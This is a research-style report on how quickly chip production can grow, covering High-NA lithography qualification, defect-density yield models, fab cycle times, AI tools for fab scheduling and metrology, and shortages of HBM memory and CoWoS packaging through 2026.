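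Chipmakers need so many test wafers partly because they have to find rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 wafers, running 100,000 wafers gives a 63% chance of seeing it, and running 300,000 gives a 95% chance. Analysis can't reveal a fault that nobody expected and that hasn't happened yet.

But printing those wafers took only a small part of the time. The newest High-NA model reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). At that speed, one machine could print 300,000 wafers in about three months, while customers took about 18 months using several slower machines. Much of the remaining time probably went on calibration, repairs, other processing steps and deciding what to change next. Automated research could speed up those decisions, and perhaps some repairs by diagnosing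 faults faster. Reliability improved gradually, with the machines available 84% of the time in July 2026, up from about 80% in February. ASML wants 90% by the end of the year.

Intel began shipping products made with High-NA scanners less than five months after Reuters reported, in February 2026, that chipmakers would need two to three more years of testing and development before they could use the machines in manufacturing. Intel could do so because it had qualified the same layers on High-NA and low-NA scanners, as ASML reported, and matched the low-NA yield. If something had gone wrong with High-NA, Intel could have gone back to low-NA without redesigning the chip. The forecast may still be right for wider use, since 14A production in 2028 would come about two years after the report.

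A fallback can also keep a slow qualification from delaying the process it is meant for. Intel has kept a low-NA option for 14A too. The new machine's benefits arrive later, but customers can use the process without them.

Cost may delay High-NA longer than testing does. SemiAnalysis estimates that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a low-NA exposure, according to More Than Moore, so High-NA saves money only when one exposure replaces at least three low-NA exposures. On that basis, it would not become cheaper for most layers until around 2030. TSMC has bought machines for testing but hasn't committed to using them in production before then.

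Large AI chips face another obstacle because a High-NA machine prints at most 429 square millimetres at once, half the usual area. A bigger chip needs two exposures that join exactly, or a larger mask format that the industry is still developing. Intel's first High-NA products are notebook processors, so they are weak evidence that fabs could soon print the largest AI processors with High-NA.

The table sorts the time for one new photoresist at a chipmaker, because it is the case with the most complete figures.

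| Kind of time | What it covers in qualifying a new photoresist | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Choosing recipes, correcting masks, planning tests and analysing results | Mostly overlaps with the tests; better choices could avoid 4 to 8 months of repeats |
| Experiment time | Patterning trials, process tests and the pilot | 5 to 14 months if everything passes the first time |
| Build time | Replacing the old stock in the fab | 2 to 3 months, including paperwork; the supplier's own expansion can take longer |
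| Permission time | Customers' approval, and the decision that the change is worth its cost | No standard length; for High-NA, cost could delay wide use until about 2030 |

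## How quickly can a fab learn to make chips that work?

A process that has passed every qualification test can still ruin most of the large chips a fab makes with it. A dust particle, a thin spot in a film or a hole that didn't open fully can stop a chip from working. During the first year or two of production, engineers trace these defects to their causes and fix the causes one by one. The industry calls this yield learning, and it can multiply the number of working AI chips a fab gets from the same number of wafers.

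### From defects to working chips

Engineers measure progress by defect density, or D0, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any defect follows from the Poisson distribution:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Y is the yield and A is the area of the chip. Nvidia's H100 processor has an area of 8.14 cm², so at a D0 of 0.10 defects per cm² it has 0.814 defects on average, and 44% of the chips have none. Halving D0 to 0.05 raises the yield to 67%. A wafer has room for about 63 chips of this size, so the fab gets 42 working chips per wafer instead of 28.

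Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a dirty machine damages one patch of a wafer and leaves the rest alone. Several defects then hit the same chip, and more of the other chips escape. For this reason the Poisson formula is far too pessimistic for large chips, according to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*. The usual refinement is the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives as

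Y = (1 + A × D0 / c)^(−c)

A small c means strong clustering, and a very large c gives the Poisson result. The table uses c = 3 as an example.

| D0 (defects per cm²) | 1 cm² chip, Poisson | 8.14 cm² chip, Poisson | 8.14 cm² chip, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 44% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 68% |

Lowering the defect density (D0) from 0.20 to 0.10 increases the output of small chips by only about a tenth but roughly doubles the output of large ones. AI companies use larger chips than phone makers do, so they have more to gain from yield learning.

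Both formulas leave out some losses. A chip without defects can still be too slow or use too much power, and others fail the stress screening before sale, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* explains. The formulas can also undercount the chips a fab can sell, because designers of large AI processors include spare blocks and switch off faulty ones.

### A cycle of learning

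To lower D0, engineers change something in the process, run wafers, measure the result and look for the cause of the remaining defects. Then they choose the next change. One pass through this loop is a cycle of learning. If each cycle removes a share g of the defects, the defect density after n cycles is

D = D_start × (1 − g)^n

Suppose a fab starts at a defect density of 0.40 and needs to reach 0.10. If each cycle removes half the defects, the fab needs two cycles. If wafers take 105 days to pass through the fab and the analysis takes another 30, the two cycles take 270 days. Instant analysis would cut that to 210 days.

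Automated research can save more time by finding more causes of defects per cycle than by finding the same causes sooner. If engineers found enough causes to remove three-quarters of the defects in each cycle, the fab would need only one cycle and would reach its target in 135 days. If the analysis were also instant, the fab would still need 105 days to process the wafers.

This example overstates the wait, because real fabs overlap their cycles. They start new wafers every day and inspect some between steps, so engineers can see certain defects within days. But many faults show up only in electrical tests near the end, and a wafer made with a fix has to go through all the later steps before anyone knows that the fix works in a finished chip.

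The gain per cycle also becomes harder to sustain as the remaining faults get smaller. If a change cuts D0 from 0.10 to 0.05, testing about 75 large chips with the change and 75 without it, a little over one wafer per group, gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the change cuts D0 only from 0.10 to 0.09, the yield rises from 44% to 48%, and the same test needs about 2,750 chips, or 44 wafers, per group. Differences between wafers increase the number of chips needed. Counting defects under a microscope can reduce it, but only for defects that a microscope can see.

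Higher production volume speeds up learning. In 2025 TSMC named volume and a wide variety of products as the main drivers of falling defect density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Different products stress a process in different ways, so each can expose faults that the others don't.

### Why a wafer spends three months in the fab

Fabs usually measure cycle time in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days and a best of 0.8. A process with 70 lithography layers would then take 70 to 105 days, or 56 in the best fabs. These figures predate EUV production but are still close to current ones. In 2025 the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus put the typical time for a 2-nanometre process at 120 days, about 1.7 days per layer if it also has 70 layers.

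Machines work on the wafer for only a small part of that time. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time* on the SemiWiki forum, jms_embedded estimates that the total time is three to five times the processing time. At 1.5 days per layer and a factor of four, each layer takes nine hours of processing, so all 70 layers take 26 days and the wafer spends the other 79 waiting.

Waiting grows with how busy the machines are. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times,

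total time = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 75%, a wafer takes four times its processing time, or 105 days in the example. At 50% it takes only twice as long, 52 days, but the fab loses a third of its output. Real fabs do better than this model because several machines share each queue, though they face the same trade-off. A research line can afford idle machines to get its results sooner. A fab that has sold every wafer can't easily do the same, and cycle times are longest when a process is new, just when engineers most need results.

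Priority lots avoid part of this trade-off. Fabs move wafers in lots, usually of 25, and a "hot lot" goes to the front of every queue. By Little's law, the average cycle time stays the same if output and the number of wafers in progress do, so other lots wait longer. If 5% of lots finish in 35 days instead of 105, the rest take about 109. If 30% do, the rest take 135. Hot lots work well for tests, which need few wafers, but a fab can't speed up most of its production this way.

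Faster test lots also make faster analysis more valuable. In the example above, two cycles with 35-day lots and 30 days of analysis take 130 days instead of 270. Instant analysis would then save 60 of those 130 days, almost half, compared with less than a quarter with normal lots.

Engineers can also test some changes without processing every layer. At 1.5 days per layer, a short loop through five layers takes about a week. If they keep a stock of wafers that have already passed through the first 40 layers, they can test a new recipe for the wiring above by processing only the last 30, which takes 45 days. These wafers can't be used to test changes to the first 40 layers.

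*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Rapidus promises to finish wafers in 50 days instead of 120, and hot lots in 15, by processing every wafer singly. In a normal lot, each wafer has to wait for the other 24. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a scanner may need one minute per wafer, yet 45 minutes can pass before the robot can take the lot away. Over 70 layers, 15 days comes to about five hours per layer, the low end of the forum estimate for processing alone, so a lot that fast would hardly queue. Rapidus markets itself on speed and had not begun mass production when it made the promise, so the figures are a target.

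### Can better scheduling shorten the queues?

Deciding which lot goes next on which machine is thinking work, and researchers have tested AI on it in simulated fabs. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, several of them at the German chipmaker Infineon, trained a system by trial and error on data from a real fab with over 1,000 machines. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) reports that the system raised output by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4%. On simpler public models of a fab, the same method cut lateness by more than 10%. The gains were smaller for the real fab partly because experts had already tuned its rules for choosing lots.

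*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger figure. In a simulator built on industrial data, its best system trained on past records produced 18% more than a fab that handles lots in order of arrival. But a simple rule, taking the lot with the shortest processing time first, produced 14% more, also compared with that fab. The system beat the rule by less than 4%, and the error ranges overlap.

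Both studies therefore suggest gains of a few percent at most over a good rule. If the number of wafers in progress stays the same, 1% more output shortens a 105-day cycle by one day, and 4% shortens it by four. At TSMC's scale even a 1% gain would be valuable, but it would hardly change the number of learning cycles in a year.

### What AI has improved in fabs so far

The most careful test of AI in process development is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a study in *Nature* by the chip-equipment maker Lam Research. In the study's game, players had to find settings, such as pressure, power and gas flow, that made a simulated machine etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape. Each recipe, or set of settings, cost $1,000 to test, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, close to real costs.

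The best human engineer reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat that cost in only 13 of 300 attempts. When the engineer did the early search and then handed the work to the best algorithm, the median cost fell to $52,000. The engineer knew roughly where to look, while the algorithm was better at the final adjustments, where many settings interact.

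Halving the cost may not halve the time. The engineers tried about four recipes per batch and the algorithms one. $105,000 pays for 21 batches of four recipes, while $52,000 pays for up to 26 batches of one, so the cheaper method could take longer if each batch has to wait for the previous one. Algorithms can propose several recipes at once, but they then have less information for choosing each one.

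The algorithms in the game also lacked the broad knowledge of technical literature that today's language models have. Kanarik and colleagues expected such knowledge to let computers take over from engineers earlier. That seems likely, though they also expected that engineers would always need more measurements close to the target, because small interactions matter most there.

AI can also do virtual metrology, which means predicting a wafer's measurements from a machine's sensor readings. Fabs can measure only a fraction of their wafers, so good predictions would help engineers find problems on the rest. They could also improve run-to-run control, in which software adjusts the recipe for the next wafers based on the last results.

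Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tested nine models on 3,622 samples from six production processes. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of data that needs no training for each process, did best on all six. Its average error was 35 to 69% of the standard deviation of the measured values. If the values follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 80%, so the model cut the error by more than half on the easiest process but by only about a seventh on the hardest. On etching it barely beat XGBoost, an older method, with an error of 13.36 against 13.39.

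Predictions like these are least reliable when the process changes, and yield learning consists of changing the process. Li and colleagues describe an earlier etching model whose average error rose from 10 to 44 when the fab started a new product with the same recipe. Their own test mixed early and late lots, and they warn that it may overestimate accuracy on later lots. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) also lists process changes as a difficulty, along with a shortage of measured examples and differences between machines.

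AI can also help find the cause of a defect. A wafer lot on an advanced process now goes through 1,000 to 2,000 linked steps and can produce 300 to 800 gigabytes of data, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. Fabs used to keep only samples or averages of this data, partly because engineers couldn't read more.

*SemiFA* (2026) describes an AI system that classifies a defect from its image, retrieves the five most similar past cases, checks the machine's alarms and readings, and ranks the likely causes. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that plans searches through a company's failure records. In one example, it attributed corrosion on a sample to chlorine and sulphur, which a laboratory analysis had already detected. Searches like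 these could save engineers days when a problem resembles an old one. But a new process has few past cases to search, and engineers still have to confirm a suspected cause by making a change and running wafers.

Chipmakers say little about how much AI helps them. SemiWiki reports that TSMC uses generative AI to adjust process settings and uses data analysis to keep its machines busy, but gives no figure for how much either helps. TSMC's tools may well be better than the published ones, because it has far more data than any outside researcher.

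### Are new processes improving faster?

Intel, TSMC and Samsung all report or appear to have faster learning on their newest processes, but the quality of the evidence varies. Two quarters before mass production, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, had a lower defect density than its three predecessors had at that stage, even though it introduced a new type of transistor. By July 2026, TSMC's next full generation, A14, was progressing faster than N2 had, according to *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026).

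AI could be part of the reason, but two other factors would also speed up learning without it. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for N2 as for the 3-nanometre process at the same stage. TSMC is also starting N2 production in several fabs at once (Shilov, 2026, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*), so a fix that engineers find in one fab can help the others.

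Before production began, Intel reported a defect density below 0.40 for its 18A process, in Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*. Analysts at BlueFin, whose report TechSpot summarises, think 18A has since reached the lower end of the range for mature processes, 0.1 to 0.2. In between, Intel's yields improved erratically for a while. An Intel executive later said the average yield on a new process improves by about 7% a month and that Intel was now keeping that pace, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. If that means 7% of the current yield, the yield doubles in about ten months.

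For the next process, 14A, Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* reports a defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. To meet the target, Intel has to halve the defect density every three and a half to six months, or roughly once every one or two trips of a wafer through the fab. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, called the pace so far the fastest since the 22-nanometre process more than a decade ago, according to TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026). He was comparing speed, so this doesn't mean that 14A has as few defects as the 22-nanometre process had at that stage, and Intel may have changed what it counts as a defect.

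The figures for Samsung come from press reports. Samsung's 2-nanometre yield rose from around 20% in the second half of 2025 to 50% for a phone processor and 60% for bitcoin-mining chips by March 2026, according to SamMobile (2026). These yields don't carry over to AI chips, which are much larger. If the phone processor had an area of 1 cm², a 50% yield would mean a D0 of about 0.7 defects per cm², and fewer than 5% of H100-sized chips would work even if the defects were clustered.

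Samsung can buy lithography machines from ASML, as TSMC does, yet Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* identifies yield as Samsung's biggest constraint at 2 nanometres. Much of its yield gap with TSMC must therefore come from knowledge of how to run the machines, and automated research might help a weaker chipmaker catch up. But TSMC gained this knowledge by processing wafers, and its contract-manufacturing revenue is about 11 times Samsung's. If learning depends mainly on volume, better analysis will close only part of the gap.

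### Could simulation replace test wafers?

If a computer could predict the yield of a process before anyone ran a wafer, the fab's cycle time would stop limiting the number of learning cycles. Engineers already simulate individual steps well. The etching game worked only because Lam Research had a realistic simulator, and mask calculation relies on simulations of how the mask will print.

A whole process is much harder to simulate, because errors add up and steps affect each other. If each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only 37% of chips would survive all of them. SemiAnalysis points out that small variations in individual steps can combine to ruin the final product, even though most machines are accurate to within a handful of atoms. A slightly uneven film may do no harm until a polishing step hundreds of operations later leaves a thin spot above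 it. A thousand steps contain about 500,000 pairs that could interact this way. Most of them don't matter, but engineers don't know in advance which ones do.

A simulation, too, would omit the unexpected faults that make qualification require so many test wafers. Some appear only after a machine has processed thousands of wafers and residue has built up on its inner walls, or when machines that should be identical differ slightly.

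Simulators also need inputs that nobody measures. Fabs can't check every wafer after every step, and at the atomic scale, measurement uncertainty can be as large as the variation engineers want to see, according to *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026).

Still, an imperfect simulation can save a lot of time. If engineers have ten possible fixes but can test only two per cycle, a model that usually ranks the right one near the top makes each cycle more likely to find it. According to Kanarik and colleagues, engineers test only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes for a typical step, so even a rough model could help them choose better recipes to test.

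Fabs also have far more data for building such models than they have used so far. At 300 to 800 gigabytes per lot, the roughly 4,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips that TSMC ships each day would generate about 50 to 130 terabytes a day. A model trained on this data could find interactions that physicists wouldn't think to include. Building it is software work, which AI systems now do quickly. A model trained on several generations of processes might also give engineers a better starting point for the next one.

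The main weakness of production data is its narrow range. A well-run fab keeps every setting close to its target, so its records contain little about what would happen at settings far from it, and a new process can require such settings. Engineers could widen the range by deliberately varying settings on some wafers, but this would ruin some of those wafers.

A chipmaker could test its simulations by predicting the yield of each experimental lot before the lot leaves the fab. If the predictions were accurate even for a new material or transistor, engineers could skip many full-length runs. Published results on virtual metrology make that unlikely soon, since changing only the product quadrupled the error. For the next few years, better models will probably reduce the number of test wafers but won't eliminate them.

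The number of cycles varies from process to process, so the table covers one full cycle on a process with 70 lithography layers.

| Kind of time | What it covers in one cycle of learning | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Analysing defects, finding causes, choosing the next change, scheduling lots | Days to weeks, partly while other wafers are in progress |
| Experiment time | Test wafers passing through the fab, then electrical tests | 10 to 15 weeks at normal priority, perhaps 5 as a hot lot; about a week for a short loop |
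| Build time | Cleaning, repairing or replacing the machine that causes the defects; production wafers, which also provide data | Days for a cleaning, months if the fab needs a new machine |
| Permission time | Customers' approval of larger changes to a process they already use | No standard length; small for a process without customers yet |

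## Are memory and packaging held back by the same delays?

An AI company can't use a working processor die until another factory joins it to high-bandwidth memory. Memory and packaging have both been scarce in recent years, but memory supply takes much longer to expand. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years. Memory makers need new fabs for a similar increase, and most of the output from those fabs will arrive in 2028 or later.

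### Why a processor needs both

A standard DDR5 memory module, the kind in a desktop computer, exchanges data over 64 lines at about 6.4 gigabits per second each, or 51 gigabytes per second in total. A stack of HBM4, the newest HBM generation, has 2,048 lines at about 8 gigabits per second each, or 2 terabytes per second. Matching the memory speed of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip would take about 300 DDR5 modules.

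An HBM stack contains 8 to 16 memory chips on top of each other, joined by vertical wires through the silicon. Each stack needs thousands of connections to the processor, and the lines on a circuit board are too wide to fit that many. TSMC therefore sets the processor and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects to the board. This arrangement is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

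The wires on an interposer are more than ten times as wide as the finest ones on the processor, so a packaging plant can print them with older lithography machines. The plant's other machines place dies, solder them down and fill the gaps. The memory chips need a full fab, and the newest also need EUV exposures.

### How Epoch AI estimated the shortage

Epoch AI compared what the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025 with world production. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre chips by estimated wafer prices. It then scaled the result up, because TSMC has about 90% of the market, and got 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it interpolated linearly between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity and got 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It measured HBM in dollars and got $31.6 billion, using Micron's figures for the size of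 the market.

To estimate demand, it worked out chip sales from company revenue and converted them into wafers and memory, using each chip's size, yield and memory capacity. It also shifted the dates to allow for the weeks between making a component and shipping the finished chip. Since most of these inputs are uncertain, it ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values.

This method produced the shares of over 90% for CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for advanced logic. The four companies used roughly 400,000 wafers for logic and at least 540,000 for packaging. Packaging takes more wafers because an interposer has to be large enough for the memory stacks as well as the processor.

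AI companies would take most CoWoS and HBM even if factories had capacity to spare, because few other products use them, so a 90% share doesn't prove a shortage by itself. The remaining share isn't necessarily spare capacity either. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers outside the four, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* connects to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls. The 12% share for logic is more informative, because logic fabs had plenty of other customers to take capacity from, while packaging plants and HBM makers had almost none.

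### How packaging expanded

| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 2.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 1.9-fold |
| End of 2026, estimated | 130,000 to 140,000 | about 1.9-fold |

The figures up to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI used. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, so all of these are outside estimates.

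Capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, almost as fast as the total computing power of the AI chips sold. Better chips can account for the difference.

TSMC could expand this quickly because packaging machines are fairly easy to get. They take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Installation and testing add a few months, so new capacity takes about a year if a building is ready. Other packaging companies are also expanding to take on some of the work.

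TSMC's packaging yield is already above 98%, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026), so automated research could add at most about 2% to output by improving it. It could do more by helping TSMC decide earlier what to buy. In July 2026, machine makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and each month of waiting delays the new capacity by a month.

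This expansion eased the shortage but did not end it. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company might raise its packaging prices by up to 20%.

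### Why memory takes longer

HBM comes from the same kind of fab as the memory in phones and PCs, but it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Its vertical wires and thousands of data lines take up space that could hold data. A stack also fails if any of its chips or joints fails. If each of 12 layers succeeds 98% of the time, 78% of stacks work. Raising each layer's success rate to 99% makes 89% of stacks work, which gives 13% more memory from the same wafers. Better yield learning therefore helps memory more than CoWoS, though engineers still need test wafers to achieve it.

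When a memory maker switches wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it gets only a quarter to a third as many bits from them. By Patel's figures, memory accounts for almost three-quarters of all the wafers needed to make a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin AI chips.

Memory makers used to get much of their growth by shrinking memory cells to fit more bits on each wafer. The finance chief of SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads in HBM, told investors in October 2026 that this is becoming harder (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*). Making more memory therefore increasingly requires more cleanroom space.

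SK hynix has to build most of that space. Its board approved the first of four fabs at Yongin, near Seoul, in July 2024, and the company planned to break ground in March 2025 and finish by May 2027, according to Asia Business Daily. In February 2026 SK hynix moved the first cleanroom's opening forward from May 2027 to February 2027. According to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*, the first section was about 85% complete by early November 2026, and the first production wafers are due from the fourth quarter of 2027. That is more than three years after the board's decision, and it is only the start of the fab's output, because five more cleanrooms will follow and the company plans to keep investing in the building until the end of 2030.

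SK hynix plans to break ground on its second Yongin fab in July 2027 and open the first cleanroom in June 2029, according to SiliconANGLE. That is 23 months, the same as for the first fab. If production again starts eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens, the first wafers will come out in early 2030.

Building on an existing site saves some time. In April 2024 SK hynix announced M15X, a fab for HBM and other memory in Cheongju, where it already had several fabs. It planned to finish construction by November 2025. Samsung is also expanding, and TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) reports progress on Samsung's P5 fab.

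SK hynix has moved up its schedule far more by changing its investment plan than by building faster. It now plans to have all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). Faster work on the first fab brought its cleanroom forward by three months. Even so, SK hynix warned that the new schedule would not meet the demand it expects for AI memory, according to Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026).

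Much of the delay therefore comes from memory makers' caution about investing. They lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023 and cut their investment, which left little spare cleanroom space when demand jumped. They are still cautious. SK hynix is constructing buildings early, but its finance chief said it will decide when to install machines according to demand. With better forecasts, memory makers might have started construction sooner.

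### The shortage reaches phones and PCs

In December 2025 the market research firm IDC warned that demand from AI data centres had caused a memory shortage that could last well into 2027 (IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025)). In the second quarter of 2026, the average price of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, rose 47% and that of flash storage rose 63% (TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026)). Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, the largest drop on record (IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026)).

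In December 2026, IDC forecast that both markets would keep shrinking. The table combines figures from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) with those from TechSpot and GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The 2025 figures for PCs and the average price follow from the growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
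|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | not given | about 180 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

GeekRadar explains that the average price rises partly because phones cost more and partly because the cheapest ones disappear. A maker of $150 phones has little margin to absorb higher memory costs.

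IDC's forecasts became much more pessimistic during 2026. In February it expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by 2% that year, according to *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (Lamba, 2026). Ten months later it expected relief only in the second half of 2028, with much of the new capacity going to AI and servers first. Other research firms are less pessimistic. Counterpoint forecasts a 6% fall in phone shipments in 2027, about half the 12.6% fall that IDC forecasts. TrendForce thinks prices for some older kinds of memory could start falling in 2027, partly because phone makers are cutting production.

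### How the binding constraint moves

Since every AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package, the scarcest of the three sets the output:

chips = min(logic, memory, packaging)

Suppose factories could package 100,000 chips a month, make memory for 130,000 and make processors for 400,000. Packaging would limit output to 100,000. Doubling packaging capacity would raise output only to 130,000, because memory would then run out. Reaching 200,000 would also require 54% more memory, which would take about three years instead of one if it required new fabs.

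Something similar has happened since 2023. Packaging was the best-known shortage at first, and in 2025 HBM was also a binding constraint. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3- and 2-nanometre capacity too, although AI chips had used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers the year before. This is partly because most AI chips of 2025 used 5-nanometre processes, while newer ones compete with phone processors for 3-nanometre wafers. Patel expects lithography machines to be the main constraint by 2030. Power can also run short, and TechSpot reports that some data-centre operators have secured chips before they had the electricity to run them.

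In a new shortage, AI companies can outbid other buyers much faster than anyone can build a fab, but they can take the same capacity only once. IDC forecasts that annual shipments will fall by about 314 million phones and 69 million PCs between 2025 and 2027. If each missing phone would have had 6 gigabytes of memory and each PC 16, that frees about 3 billion gigabytes a year. HBM takes 3.5 times the wafer area per bit, so the same capacity could make about 850 million gigabytes of it a year, enough for three million processors with 288 gigabytes each, the amount on Nvidia's Rubin chip. That is almost four times as many processors as the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

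That extra memory would raise AI companies' yearly supply only once. To raise it again, they would have to take more memory from phones and PCs. According to TechSpot, AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory production, so taking all the rest would only double their share. If their need for memory grows as fast as the computing power of the chips sold, which doubles every nine months, that would cover only nine months of growth.

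Automated research can make existing memory go further without a new fab, for example by compressing what a model has to store. It can also speed up reallocation and make investment decisions better informed. The table compares how long it takes to add capacity; the memory figures come from SK hynix's plans for Yongin.

| Kind of time | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Planning the line and choosing machines, mostly before ordering | Designing the fab and its memory chips, mostly alongside construction |
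| Experiment time | Tests of the new line, part of the few months after the machines arrive | Test wafers and yield learning, part of the 8 to 10 months between the first cleanroom and the first production wafers |
| Build time | 7 to 9 months for the machines, then installation | About 23 months from breaking ground to the first cleanroom, then most of the 8 to 10 months |
| Permission time | Dividing orders among machine makers; no fixed length | Deciding to invest; 8 months from the board's decision to the planned start of the first fab, and possibly years before that |

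## Could money, robots or a different technology remove the physical delays?

Chipmakers could shorten today's delays by spending more, using robots, printing chips in another way, or starting work before they know they will need it. Estimates of how much this could help vary widely. An engineer at a Samsung fab expects advanced AI to add a few percentage points to the yearly growth of chip capacity, while several researchers outside the industry expect the number of automated factories to double every year or so.

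### The sceptical estimate

The engineer, who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, imagines AI systems that do all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer starts from a forecast by the industry association SEMI that capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks these AI systems would raise that rate by 20 to 30%, to between 16.8% and 18.2%, over two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots.

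If capacity grows 14% a year without AI, it will reach 1.48 times its starting level in three years. With AI, growth of 16.8 to 18.2% a year would bring it to 1.59 to 1.65 times, which is 8 to 11% more. The industry would reach 1.65 times without AI about ten months later. The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace an 11% increase takes about six weeks.

Most of the engineer's reasons agree with the evidence on individual production steps. Suppliers can't expand scanner production quickly, test wafers need months in the fab, and changing a setting in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350. The engineer realistically expects better planning to shorten fab construction by three to six months. Results from real fabs also support a modest estimate. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said AI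 had raised productivity in the company's fabs and mentioned a gain of 1 or 2%.

But the engineer calls the 20 to 30% a guess from experience and reading, and doesn't calculate it from these reasons. The stated confidence of 70 to 80% applies only to the analysis of the bottlenecks. The engineer also asks about the next decade but answers for two to three years, when most new output will come from fabs that companies have already started. If the higher rate lasted ten years, capacity would be 44% larger than without AI.

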